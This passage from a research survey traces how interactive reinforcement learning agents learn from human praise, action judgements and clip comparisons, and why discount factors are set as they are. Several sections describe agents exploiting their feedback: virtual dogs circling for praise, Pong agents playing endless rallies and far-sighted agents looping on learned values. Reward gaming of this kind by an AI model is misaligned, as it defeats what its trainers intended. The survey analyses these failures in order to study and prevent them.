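| *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* | Maze | Human reward after one demonstration | 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 compared |
| Facial-feedback study (Li and colleagues) | Infinite Mario | Key presses | 0 |
| Voice study (Knierim and colleagues) | Simulated robot in a grid | Spoken "yes" or "no" | 0 |
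| GUIDE (Zhang and colleagues) | Bowling and two maze searches | Mouse position, plus a coded reward | 0.99 |
| Pref-GUIDE (Ji and Chen) | Same as GUIDE | GUIDE's recorded ratings | Not reported |

Low discount factors are still the most common among these seven systems, which exclude COACH and similar systems that treat feedback as a judgement of the action. Four use γ = 0, and only GUIDE settled on a high value. Li and colleagues mention another exception, face valuing, which learns from a user's facial expressions and maximises a discounted sum of future human reward. Its tests involved a single, well-trained user.

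All four systems with γ = 0 descend from TAMER, so they largely inherited their discount factor. Five of the seven systems before 2012 used intermediate values of 0.7 to 0.9, but among later systems these values appear only in the demonstration study, which compared several settings. GUIDE's use of 0.99 fits the advice from 2015 only in part, because its tasks end at the goal. A penalty protects it from positive circuits, and its designers could write that penalty themselves because they knew the goal in advance.

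## 2015 to 2021: feedback as a judgement of the action

The second explanation for low discount factors is that trainers may use reward to say that an action was right, rather than to give the agent something to accumulate. Such a judgement already accounts for the action's future consequences, so an agent that adds up these judgements counts those consequences twice. This was Knox and Stone's original reason for using γ = 0 in TAMER.

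### An early hint from agents with two rewards

The first evidence came from agents that had both a programmed reward and a trainer. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described programmed reward as flawless, because it defines the task, but poor in information, and human reward as rich in information but flawed. For example, a chess program may get a single reward at the end of a game, while a trainer can judge every move. Knox and Stone took models of human reward from finished TAMER sessions and tried eight ways of using them to help an agent that learned from programmed reward in the mountain car task.

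Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four most successful methods and added a second task, cart pole, in which a cart has to move to keep a pole balanced on it. In the table, H is the human reward that the model predicts for an action, Q is the agent's estimate of the action's long-term value, and β sets how much H counts.

| Method | How the agent uses H |
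|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βH to the programmed reward and learns from the total |
| Q augmentation | Adds βH to Q, both when choosing actions and when learning |
| Action biasing | Adds βH to Q only when choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest H with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual |

Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. Reward shaping, the only method that sums human reward over time like ordinary reward, helped in mountain car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even at the best β. Q augmentation came in between. Knox and Stone concluded that the model helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly, and less when it changes the agent's learned values more.

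Positive circuits can't easily explain the cart pole result. An attempt ends when the pole falls, so an agent that prolongs the attempt to collect more praise is doing what the trainer wants. The second explanation, that feedback is a judgement of the action, fits better. Knox and Stone wrote that human reward resembles an action value, the Q of Q-learning, more than ordinary reward. But they had only one human reward model for cart pole, trained by one of them. Adding anything to the programmed reward also distorts what the agent learns from it, even if the addition isn't a judgement.

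### Testing whether people use reward as a message

Ho and several colleagues directly tested what people mean when they give reward. There was reason to expect people to use it as an incentive because, as Ho points out in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* (2015), they respond to incentives themselves and readily explain other people's actions by what those people want.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task in which the two uses of reward have different results. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. People teach the dog to walk to the house along the path, which takes four moves.

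They described two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner tries to maximise the discounted sum of feedback, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action-feedback learner treats each signal as a judgement of whether the move was right or wrong, and on every tile it takes the move with the best feedback. The two learners behave identically when γ is low enough, so an agent with γ = 0 is equivalent to an action-feedback learner.

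Suppose the owner gives +1 for each step forward along the path and for leaving the garden, and −1 for every other move. An action-feedback learner walks straight to the house. A reward-maximising dog that is one step from the house can instead step down into the garden, left onto the path, then up and right along it, collecting −1, +1, +1 and +1 and returning to where it started. If entering the house earns +1 and ends the feedback, the loop has the higher return at any γ above about 0.74. The owner has created a positive circuit even though they punish mistakes as heavily as they reward correct moves.

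*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer series of experiments with this task. In the first, which also appears in the 2015 paper, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. The participants rated each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

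Of the 39 people, 36 gave ratings that contained at least one positive circuit. For loops through the garden, Ho and colleagues counted a circuit only if the same person had judged that a dog would rather have that mixture of punishment and reward than nothing. So these people created circuits that, by their own account, a dog would find worth repeating. A surplus of praise makes positive circuits more likely, but people created them here even though the average of all ratings was −0.03.

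The ratings fell into two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the action-feedback model predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the garden, which Ho and colleagues had not predicted. This second pattern makes the circuits worse, because the dog can walk up and down the path and earn praise on every move. It is also a problem for short-sighted learning, because a dog with γ = 0 would learn to stay on the path but not which way to walk, unless the trainer praised forward steps more.

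Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people to test whether people use a treat as a reward but "good dog" as a message. Half could give only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half could give only verbal feedback. Positive circuits appeared in the ratings of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

### What trainers did when the learner exploited them

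People may give feedback differently when they teach one dog over time than when they rate isolated moves. A trainer using incentives to shape behaviour might praise the dog generously at first, then withdraw the praise once it knows the way. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog that seemed to improve over several days, whatever the trainer did. On the last day, after two faultless days, the dog walked in a loop of six moves through the path and the garden. Trainers still gave the loop an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

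In a second version with 41 trainers, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total was +0.19, not significantly different from zero. Trainers had reduced their rewards for correct moves along the path, but these rewards were still about 0.43 on the final loop, close to the value of ordinary praise. This version is weaker evidence for the communication view than the first, because trainers did slowly move towards a reward scheme without circuits.

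The last three experiments used dogs, or in one case a virtual child, that actually learned from the feedback. Each had 180 trainers, divided among four reward-maximising learners and two learners that inferred which policy the trainer had in mind. The inferring learners start with a list of possible policies and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each after every piece of feedback. A treat for a move multiplies the odds of a policy that includes the move, relative to one that doesn't, by about 7.4. Praise multiplies them by 2.7, and doing nothing leaves them unchanged. The learner then takes the move that is most likely to be right.

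Trainers taught all the learners to stay on the path, but only those that inferred a policy consistently went into the house. The others walked around collecting praise. The task was not too hard for them, since all six kinds of learner mastered it in simulations where a program rewarded only entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

People did not switch to such a scheme when their learners exploited them. They did not reduce the reward for correct moves along the path more for reward-maximising learners than for the others in any of the three experiments. In the first, they gave slightly more to learners that planned ahead with a map of the grid than to those that learned by trial and error. In two of the three experiments, learners that were better at maximising reward were clearly harder to teach, just as a better planner did worse in the episodic maze with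 a pit.

These results may not conflict with the maze experiment of 2012, in which trainers of far-sighted robots gave a lower ratio of reward to punishment. Ho and colleagues looked at the feedback for correct moves, while the ratio covers all moves. Trainers may punish a misbehaving learner more often and still praise each correct step as much as before, which would leave many of the circuits in place.

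Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using reward as communication. The experiments support this better than the idea that people design incentives, but a trainer could also be trying to set incentives and failing. To remove a circuit, a trainer must notice that the dog circles because of the praise, and trainers had at most 100 moves to work this out. The trainer's intention hardly matters for the choice of discount factor, since the agent receives the same signals either way.

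### Why a message should not fade when the feedback stops

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), from the same group, also gives a theoretical reason for treating feedback as a message. It distinguishes reward, which is a feature of an experience, from value, which is a prediction of the reward an action will lead to. For example, a mother encourages her toddler, who is struggling to open a box, and then leaves the room. The child keeps trying because she learned from the encouragement that she was making progress, and so that trying had value. If she had been working for the encouragement itself, she would have stopped when it ended, as an animal gives up a path that no longer leads to honey.

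This matters in practice for artificial agents because trainers stop giving feedback when they are satisfied. An agent that records missing feedback as a reward of zero, as VI-TAMER does, gradually unlearns the behaviour that pleased its trainer. To prevent this, a designer has to know what the trainer compares each action with.

### Three signals for one decision

A natural candidate is the advantage, which says how much better or worse an action is than following a given policy from the same state:

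A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. V(s) is the return from following the policy from state s onwards.

Suppose a robot stands at a crossing. If it goes left, it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it goes straight on, it gets nothing for that move and 2 for the next. If it goes right, it gets nothing and then 5. If later reward counts in full, the three moves are worth 1, 2 and 5.

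A trainer could give the robot the plain reward for each move, the move's advantage over the robot's current policy, or its advantage over the best policy. Later researchers also tried to learn the advantage over the best policy from people's comparisons of behaviour.

| Signal for the first move | Left | Straight on | Right | Move with the highest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | Left |
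| Advantage over the current policy, if the robot usually goes left | 0 | 1 | 4 | Right |
| The same, if it usually goes straight on | −1 | 0 | 3 | Right |
| The same, if it usually goes right | −4 | −3 | 0 | Right |
| Advantage over the best policy | −4 | −3 | 0 | Right |

With γ = 0, the robot learns the wrong move from plain reward because it ignores the later reward of 5. Training it on the advantage relative to the best policy fixes this, since that advantage never changes and already accounts for future reward.

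The advantage over the current policy also identifies the best move in every row, but its values change as the robot learns, and the robot gets a signal only for the move it makes. Suppose it stores the latest signal for each move and starts by going left, which gives 0. It tries going straight on, gets 1 and makes that its habit, after which the signal for going straight on falls to 0. Then it tries going right, gets 3 and makes that its new habit, and that signal also falls to 0. The robot has now found the best move, but its model contains 0 for all three moves, so it no longer shows which is best. The robot would have to go left and straight on again, and receive −4 and −3, before its model ranked going right highest.

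### Bad, alright and good dogs

Whether this happens with real trainers depends on whether they judge an action against what the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

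In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so trainers in all three groups saw the same first step. They rated it from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Advantage over the dog's current policy | Advantage over the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive | Negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero | Negative |
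| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative | Negative |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. Feedback for the bad dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the other two (p < 0.01), but feedback for the alright and good dogs did not differ reliably. Feedback for an action therefore depends on what the agent did before, so a fixed table of rewards cannot reproduce it.

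MacGlashan and colleagues model human feedback as an action's advantage over the current policy, but the results fit this model only in part. An alright dog that takes its usual route does no better or worse than before, so it should get about zero, yet it got the lowest average feedback. Advantage over the best policy would explain that low average but not the praise for the bad dog. Perhaps trainers mix the two standards, or had lost patience with a dog that made the same detour for the third time. In the experiments with improving dogs, praise for correct moves shrank as the dog adopted them, which fits the model, but it was still far from zero after seven perfect days.

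### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for feedback of this kind and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Actor-critic methods have two parts. The actor is the policy, a set of adjustable numbers θ that determine the probability π(s, a) of each action. The critic learns to predict the return and tells the actor whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, which is an estimate of the advantage. COACH has no critic, because the trainer supplies that estimate. After each action it changes the policy directly:

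θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Here f is the trainer's feedback, α is the learning rate, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the agent has one adjustable preference for each of two actions, both actions start with a probability of 50%, and α is 0.2. If the trainer gives +1 for the first action, the preference for that action rises by 0.1, the other preference falls by 0.1, and the first action's probability rises to 55%. If the robot at the crossing used this rule, it would keep going to the right even after the signal for that move had dropped to zero.

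The rule contains no discount factor, so the trainer decides how much the future matters when judging whether an action was good. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that if the trainer's feedback f equals the advantage on average, the rule raises the policy's discounted return until no small change to the policy improves it. They acknowledge that a trainer can't see the agent's policy directly and has to guess it from the agent's behaviour.

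COACH's developers tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of them trained the robot with a game controller, and it learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, or to go to the cylinder after the trainer had used the ball as a lure. The trainer was an expert using methods that COACH was designed for, so the comparison shows what COACH can do under those conditions, not how well it would work with ordinary users.

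TAMER's difficulty came from treating feedback as examples of a fixed reward. Suppose the trainer teaches the robot to stay still near the ball with ten quick presses, which add up to +10, and to move forward near the cylinder with +5. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stays still, and the trainer confirms this with a single press. TAMER then lowers its prediction for staying still towards +1. Once the prediction falls below +5, the robot moves forward instead. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this fault reliably on the real robot. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The 2009 version of TAMER doesn't update without feedback, so silence doesn't lower its predictions, but weak positive feedback can.

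The version of COACH on the robot applied each piece of feedback to more than one action. It skipped the latest 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time, then gave earlier actions less weight the further back they were. For feedback of +1 or −1, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, it halved only every 3.8 minutes, so one press could strengthen nearly everything the robot had done in the session. The trainer could therefore choose how much of the past to reward with each press, which a fixed discount factor doesn't allow.

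### The comparison of 2021

Different people give different kinds of feedback, so a useful algorithm should handle several. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three: plain reward, the action's advantage over the current policy, and "policy feedback", which is 1 if the action is the one the trainer wants and 0 otherwise. The paper shows that COACH can learn the wrong behaviour from plain reward, because it has no discount factor and, unless credit is made to fade, it credits later reward to earlier actions in full. In the paper's example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Going right is better if the task's γ is below 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever γ is.

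Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of signal, although with plain reward or advantage it may converge to a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

Shah and colleagues then compared E-COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with every signal. TAMER did well with policy feedback, faltered with plain reward and had difficulty with advantage. As in the crossing example, it faltered with plain reward because a learner with γ = 0 gives no weight to later rewards. Its difficulty with advantage is less certain, since the paper cites other experiments in which TAMER handled that signal well.

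A program gave all the feedback, so the comparison shows what each algorithm can learn from a signal but not which signal people give. Shah and colleagues cite the 2019 experiments as evidence that people don't usually give plain reward. If so, TAMER's worst case is rare in practice.

### Where the two explanations disagree

The two explanations often predict the same thing, because a trainer who praises correct moves creates the loops that trap a far-sighted agent. In the experiments with learning dogs, each day ended at the house, so a far-sighted learner should fail under either explanation.

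In the continuing maze, where the task goes on after the goal, a high γ did no harm, as it should have if adding up judgements were a mistake in itself. The proof by Shah and colleagues for policy feedback shows why. If every right action earns 1 and every other action 0, forever, then the policy the trainer wants earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mistake removes a term from the sum. Adding up judgements therefore leads to the right policy at every γ between 0 and 1. But the proof relies on feedback that never stops, and if feedback stops at the goal, a loop can again earn more than the right policy.

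If trainers gave exact advantages, a high discount factor would be safe even in a task that ends. The advantage over the best policy is never above zero, so no loop can have a positive total. The advantage over the current policy can be positive, but Shah and colleagues show that the signals for later actions average zero as long as the agent follows that policy. Adding them makes learning noisier without changing what the agent learns on average. So a high discount factor is not harmful just because trainers look ahead. The harm comes from trainers who keep giving +1 where an exact advantage would be 0, and the positive circuits explanation is still needed to account for it.

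Only robots with a high discount factor found a way around the obstacle in the blocked-path test, so they used the feedback as more than a list of right moves. Such a list contains no goal to plan for, so looking ahead should also be useless if feedback provides nothing else. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that short-sighted learning avoids the circuits but prevents useful generalisation.

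The judgement explanation does better where positive circuits are harmless or absent. It fits the cart pole result and covers systems whose tasks never end, such as Cobot, to which Knox and Stone's argument about episodic tasks doesn't apply. If circuits are the only problem, a designer can let the task continue after the goal and keep treating feedback as reward. But if trainers judge actions against the agent's current behaviour, the learning rule has to change, because setting γ to 0 does not stop a fixed reward model from unlearning an action when the praise for it fades.

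## 2017 to 2024: learning from comparisons of behaviour

The systems described so far learned from signals that a trainer gave while watching the agent act. In a method that became widespread after 2017, people instead watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises that reward. The discount factor is usually high, which makes this method the main exception to the pattern of low values. Later research suggests that the fitted function may not be a reward, and that γ = 0 might work just as well.

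### From choices to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people choose between clips of their behaviour. The agents needed far more practice than anyone could watch, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to choose. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them.

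To fit the reward function, the program assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward in it. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person chooses the first clip is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

P is 50% when the sums are equal, 73% when the first is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. The program adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. It keeps collecting new comparisons as the agent learns.

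With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' coded rewards. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no coded reward.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used γ = 0.995 for simulated robots and γ = 0.99 for Atari. The robots took 15 to 60 steps in a 1.5-second clip, so their effective horizon of 200 steps lasted between 5 and 20 seconds. In Atari, the effective horizon lasted about 7 seconds. Both horizons are several times as long as a clip, so the agents planned much further ahead than people could see when comparing clips.

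Christiano and colleagues reused settings that worked well with coded rewards, rather than choosing these values to suit human feedback, and did not report trying other discount factors. Their results show that far-sighted learning from people can work in large tasks, but not that it works better than short-sighted learning.

Comparisons also avoid the excess of praise that caused trouble in the maze, because each choice favours one behaviour over another, however generous people are. The program then shifts the predicted rewards so that they average zero.

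### Why the agents never saw an episode end

Christiano and colleagues removed every episode ending that depended on the agent's behaviour. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, but they gave a penalty instead and let the episode continue. The Atari games still restarted, but the agents got no signal that a game had ended, so they experienced one continuous episode.

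Their reason was that an episode's end reveals something about the task. Suppose an untrained reward function predicts 0.1 for every step. If falling ends the episode, a far-sighted robot learns to stay upright before anyone has compared any clips. If the function predicts −0.1 instead, the robot learns to fall as soon as it can.

Hiding the ends of episodes also solves a problem with the reward function. Comparing clips of equal length doesn't show how high rewards are overall. Adding 1 to the reward for every step adds 25 to each 25-step Atari clip, so the difference between the clips stays the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. A reward of +1 per step would fit people's comparisons equally well, but it would make a far-sighted agent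 avoid the goal. They suspect this is partly why researchers so often give all episodes the same length.

The agent in Christiano and colleagues' setup never sees an episode end, so adding a constant to every reward does no harm, as in the continuing maze. The setup therefore fits Knox and Stone's 2015 advice.

The agents trained by Christiano and colleagues could still get stuck in loops. In one test, the program used only comparisons from the start of training. Some agents that played Pong, a table-tennis game, then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The researchers attribute this to a reward function that captured only part of the task, and conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

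### Two models of what people compare

The formula above assumes that people compare the sum of reward in each clip, which researchers call the partial return. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results and later reward counts in full, a clip's regret is

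regret = V*(start) − [sum of reward in the clip + V*(end)]

V*(s) is the highest return that an agent could get from state s onwards.

Suppose each move gives a reward of -1 and the agent starts five moves from its goal. In one clip it makes two moves away from the goal, and in the other two moves towards it.

| | Two steps away | Two steps towards |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
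| Best return from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best return from the end | −7 | −3 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of being chosen, by sum of reward | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of being chosen, by regret | 2% | 98% |

Most people would surely choose the second clip. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has more reward so far, but the second has less regret.

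The models agree if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The best possible return is then the same from the start of both clips and zero from the end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated people compare whole episodes, and cites the 2022 findings as a reason not to label short clips by their sum of reward. But it's harder to work out which actions in a long episode made it better.

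Comparisons based on regret can also reveal more about what a person wants than comparisons based on reward. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If winning gave only 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A person who compared rewards without ever making a mistake would rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their choices would not show whether the agent should gamble. A person who compared regret would prefer the gamble in the first case and playing safe in the second, whether the gamble won or lost. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, choices based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies.

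But this person would have to prefer a gamble that lost to a safe choice whenever the gamble had been wise. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on how they are asked.

### If people compare regret, the discount factor drops out

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people compare behaviours by regret but the program treats their preferences as comparisons of summed reward.

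A clip's regret is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones. Each action's shortfall is its optimal advantage with the sign reversed, so the clip with less regret has the higher sum of optimal advantages. The program fits a function whose sums explain people's choices, so the function approximates the optimal advantage, and the program then uses it as a reward.

If the program learns the optimal advantage exactly, this mistake doesn't change which policy is best, at any discount factor. The best action in each state has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. When an agent uses these numbers as its reward r:

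1. No reward is above 0, so no return can be above 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such an action gets a return of 0, so the best return from every state is exactly 0.
3. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the best return from the next state, or r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a).

The discount factor has no effect because it multiplies a future value of zero. The action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest return, so γ = 0 is enough. People's judgements still take the future into account, as Knox and Stone had argued for TAMER, but here one can prove it. Knox and colleagues also apply this analysis to language models, which are mostly trained on comparisons of single replies.

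The result may explain why the method of Christiano and colleagues works even if its assumption about people is wrong. A far-sighted agent that treats the optimal advantage as reward learns the right policy, and may learn it faster. In 100 simulated grid tasks, Q-learning needed less practice with a learned optimal advantage than with the task's true reward, because the best action already has the highest immediate reward. But the agent then doesn't need to plan ahead, since it could simply take the action with the highest learned advantage.

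Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the planning. They build on a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for varying its actions, in which an action's optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it. Their program can therefore adjust the policy to fit people's choices without learning a reward function. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. It also avoids the problem of the unknown constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, and adding a constant to their logarithms would change that sum.

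### Loops in the learned function

A program that learns from a limited number of comparisons only approximates the optimal advantage, so the highest value it gives any action in a state may not be 0. This makes no difference at γ = 0 if the same action still has the highest value, but a far-sighted agent adds up the errors over future steps.

The unknown constant is one source of such errors. In the task where each move has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0, and a step away has −2 because it adds two moves, the step itself and the step back. The table shows what happens when the learned values are all too high by the same amount.

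| Amount added to every value | Step towards the goal | Step away | Total for one step each way | What a far-sighted agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes to the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Goes to the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Steps back and forth forever |

An agent with γ = 0 goes to the goal in all three cases, because a step towards it always has the higher value. With γ = 0.999, the agent in the last row can get a return of about 500 by stepping back and forth, but only about 7.5 by walking five moves to the goal. This is the same kind of positive circuit described in 2012, but here it occurs without anyone giving too much praise.

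Errors in the opposite direction cause problems in tasks that are best continued forever. If every loop has a negative total reward, a far-sighted agent ends the task to avoid further losses.

In 2023, Knox and colleagues tested whether the highest total around any loop predicts when a far-sighted agent does worse than a short-sighted one. They used 90 very small grid tasks, 60 where it was best to reach an end and 30 where it was best to go on forever. A program made all the choices between clips by comparing their regret. They varied the number of comparisons, the clip length and whether the choices contained random errors, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run, one agent took the action with the highest learned value, which is the same as using γ = 0, and another treated the learned values as reward with γ = 0.999.

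The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the remaining two, both agents were close to the best possible performance. The evidence for the prediction is strong within these tasks, but Knox and colleagues developed the prediction by studying the same 90 tasks, so a new set would have been a better test. They also couldn't explain when the learned values will contain a loop with a positive total, so a designer can't tell in advance which way an agent will err.

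Shifting the values in each state so that the highest is 0 removes the difference between the agents. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people had compared sums of reward after all.

They suggest adding steps after the end of an episode instead. The agent stays in the end state, where each further step has a reward of 0, and some of the clips that people compare include these steps. Suppose one clip shows an agent reaching the goal on its first move and staying there for two more steps, while another shows three good moves elsewhere. Both have zero regret, so people should choose each about half the time. If the program added a constant to the value of every move made before the episode ends, the first clip's sum would rise by that constant and the second's by three times as much. The program would then wrongly predict that people favour one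 clip, so training would tend to keep the constant near 0.

In 30 larger grid tasks, the added steps moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not to 0 itself. Far-sighted agents did poorly without the added steps and much better with them, while agents with γ = 0 did about equally well either way. Knox and colleagues still warn that the learned function often gives an agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

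### How well regret predicts people's choices

All of this depends on whether people compare regret. The main evidence comes from the 2022 study, in which Knox and colleagues showed people clips of a delivery van in a grid of 100 squares. The van lost money on every move, could pick up coins or hit roadblocks, and earned $50 at its destination or lost $50 if it hit a sheep. Before seeing the clips, people learned these amounts and drove the van themselves. The final data contain 1,812 choices by 50 people.

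| Model | Average prediction error (cross-entropy) | Equivalent probability given to each actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts the choices better than the sum-of-reward model, but neither predicts them well. (The last column is e raised to minus the error.) Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which the sum-of-reward model can't explain.

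The regret model also led to better reward functions when data were scarce. With large sets of choices, both models always produced nearly perfect driving, and the regret model did only slightly better. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of choices purely to help the sum-of-reward model, so the comparison was not biased against it. Without that batch, the sum-of-reward model produced worse driving than moving the van at random.

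Other evidence is less direct. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that five volunteers saw each clip's total reward, yet in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. This is consistent with people judging by regret, but the volunteers may simply have wanted something that the coded reward did not measure. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by how they expect it to continue and by what the writer could have done instead. It cites psychological research, and its regret-based training method improved performance, but better training results don't show how people make their choices.

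Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point to the 2017 robots, whose learned reward functions seemed to reward behaviour that usually came before high reward, as a sign that people anticipate later reward. But Christiano and colleagues reported this for 1,400 comparisons per task. Only their simulated people made that many, and they counted only the reward inside each clip, so anticipation by real people can't have been the cause. The driving game Enduro is a better example, because people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car.

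Christiano and colleagues told people to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it, not what might follow. People who do this should come closer to comparing sums of reward, so which model best describes their choices may depend on what the designer asks.

### Asking people to follow one model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose without changing what they want. They reused the delivery task and compared each treated group with a control group.

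| What they changed | People per group | Closer to sum of reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the sum of reward or the regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught this in one task and tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to compare sums of reward, and which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to compare regret. The groups were small, and the tests treated every choice as a separate observation even though each person made dozens, so the significance of the results is probably overstated.

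Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that people who had learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it to a new task. There was also less room for improvement. In that experiment, regret fitted the choices of people without special training better than sums of reward fitted the choices of people trained to compare those sums. This supports the 2022 finding with new participants and a second task. However, both studies come from overlapping teams and use simple grids whose rewards the participants knew.

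A designer could thus choose the discount factor first and then ask people for feedback that suits it. Judgements of decisions suit γ = 0, while judgements of immediate outcomes require an agent that looks ahead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second option by teaching people to calculate sums of reward. People did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to such choices, which can leave the best policy undetermined.

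### When people are wrong about the best decision

Regret compares behaviour with the best possible decisions, so to judge by regret a person has to know what those decisions are. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often don't know, and that this is one reason for building AI systems.

In their example, a robot must reach a treasure on the right-hand side of a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. If a program treats this preference as a comparison of regret, and its model of the grid has a dead end on the left, it infers that there must be something valuable on the left.

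Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a clip by adding the reward in it to their own estimate of the reward that will follow. A program that fits the reward and the estimate separately can learn that the person wants the treasure and discard the mistaken belief about the grid. They prove that this method recovers the right reward function under certain assumptions, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The method also works if people compare only sums of reward, since their estimate of what follows is then zero everywhere.

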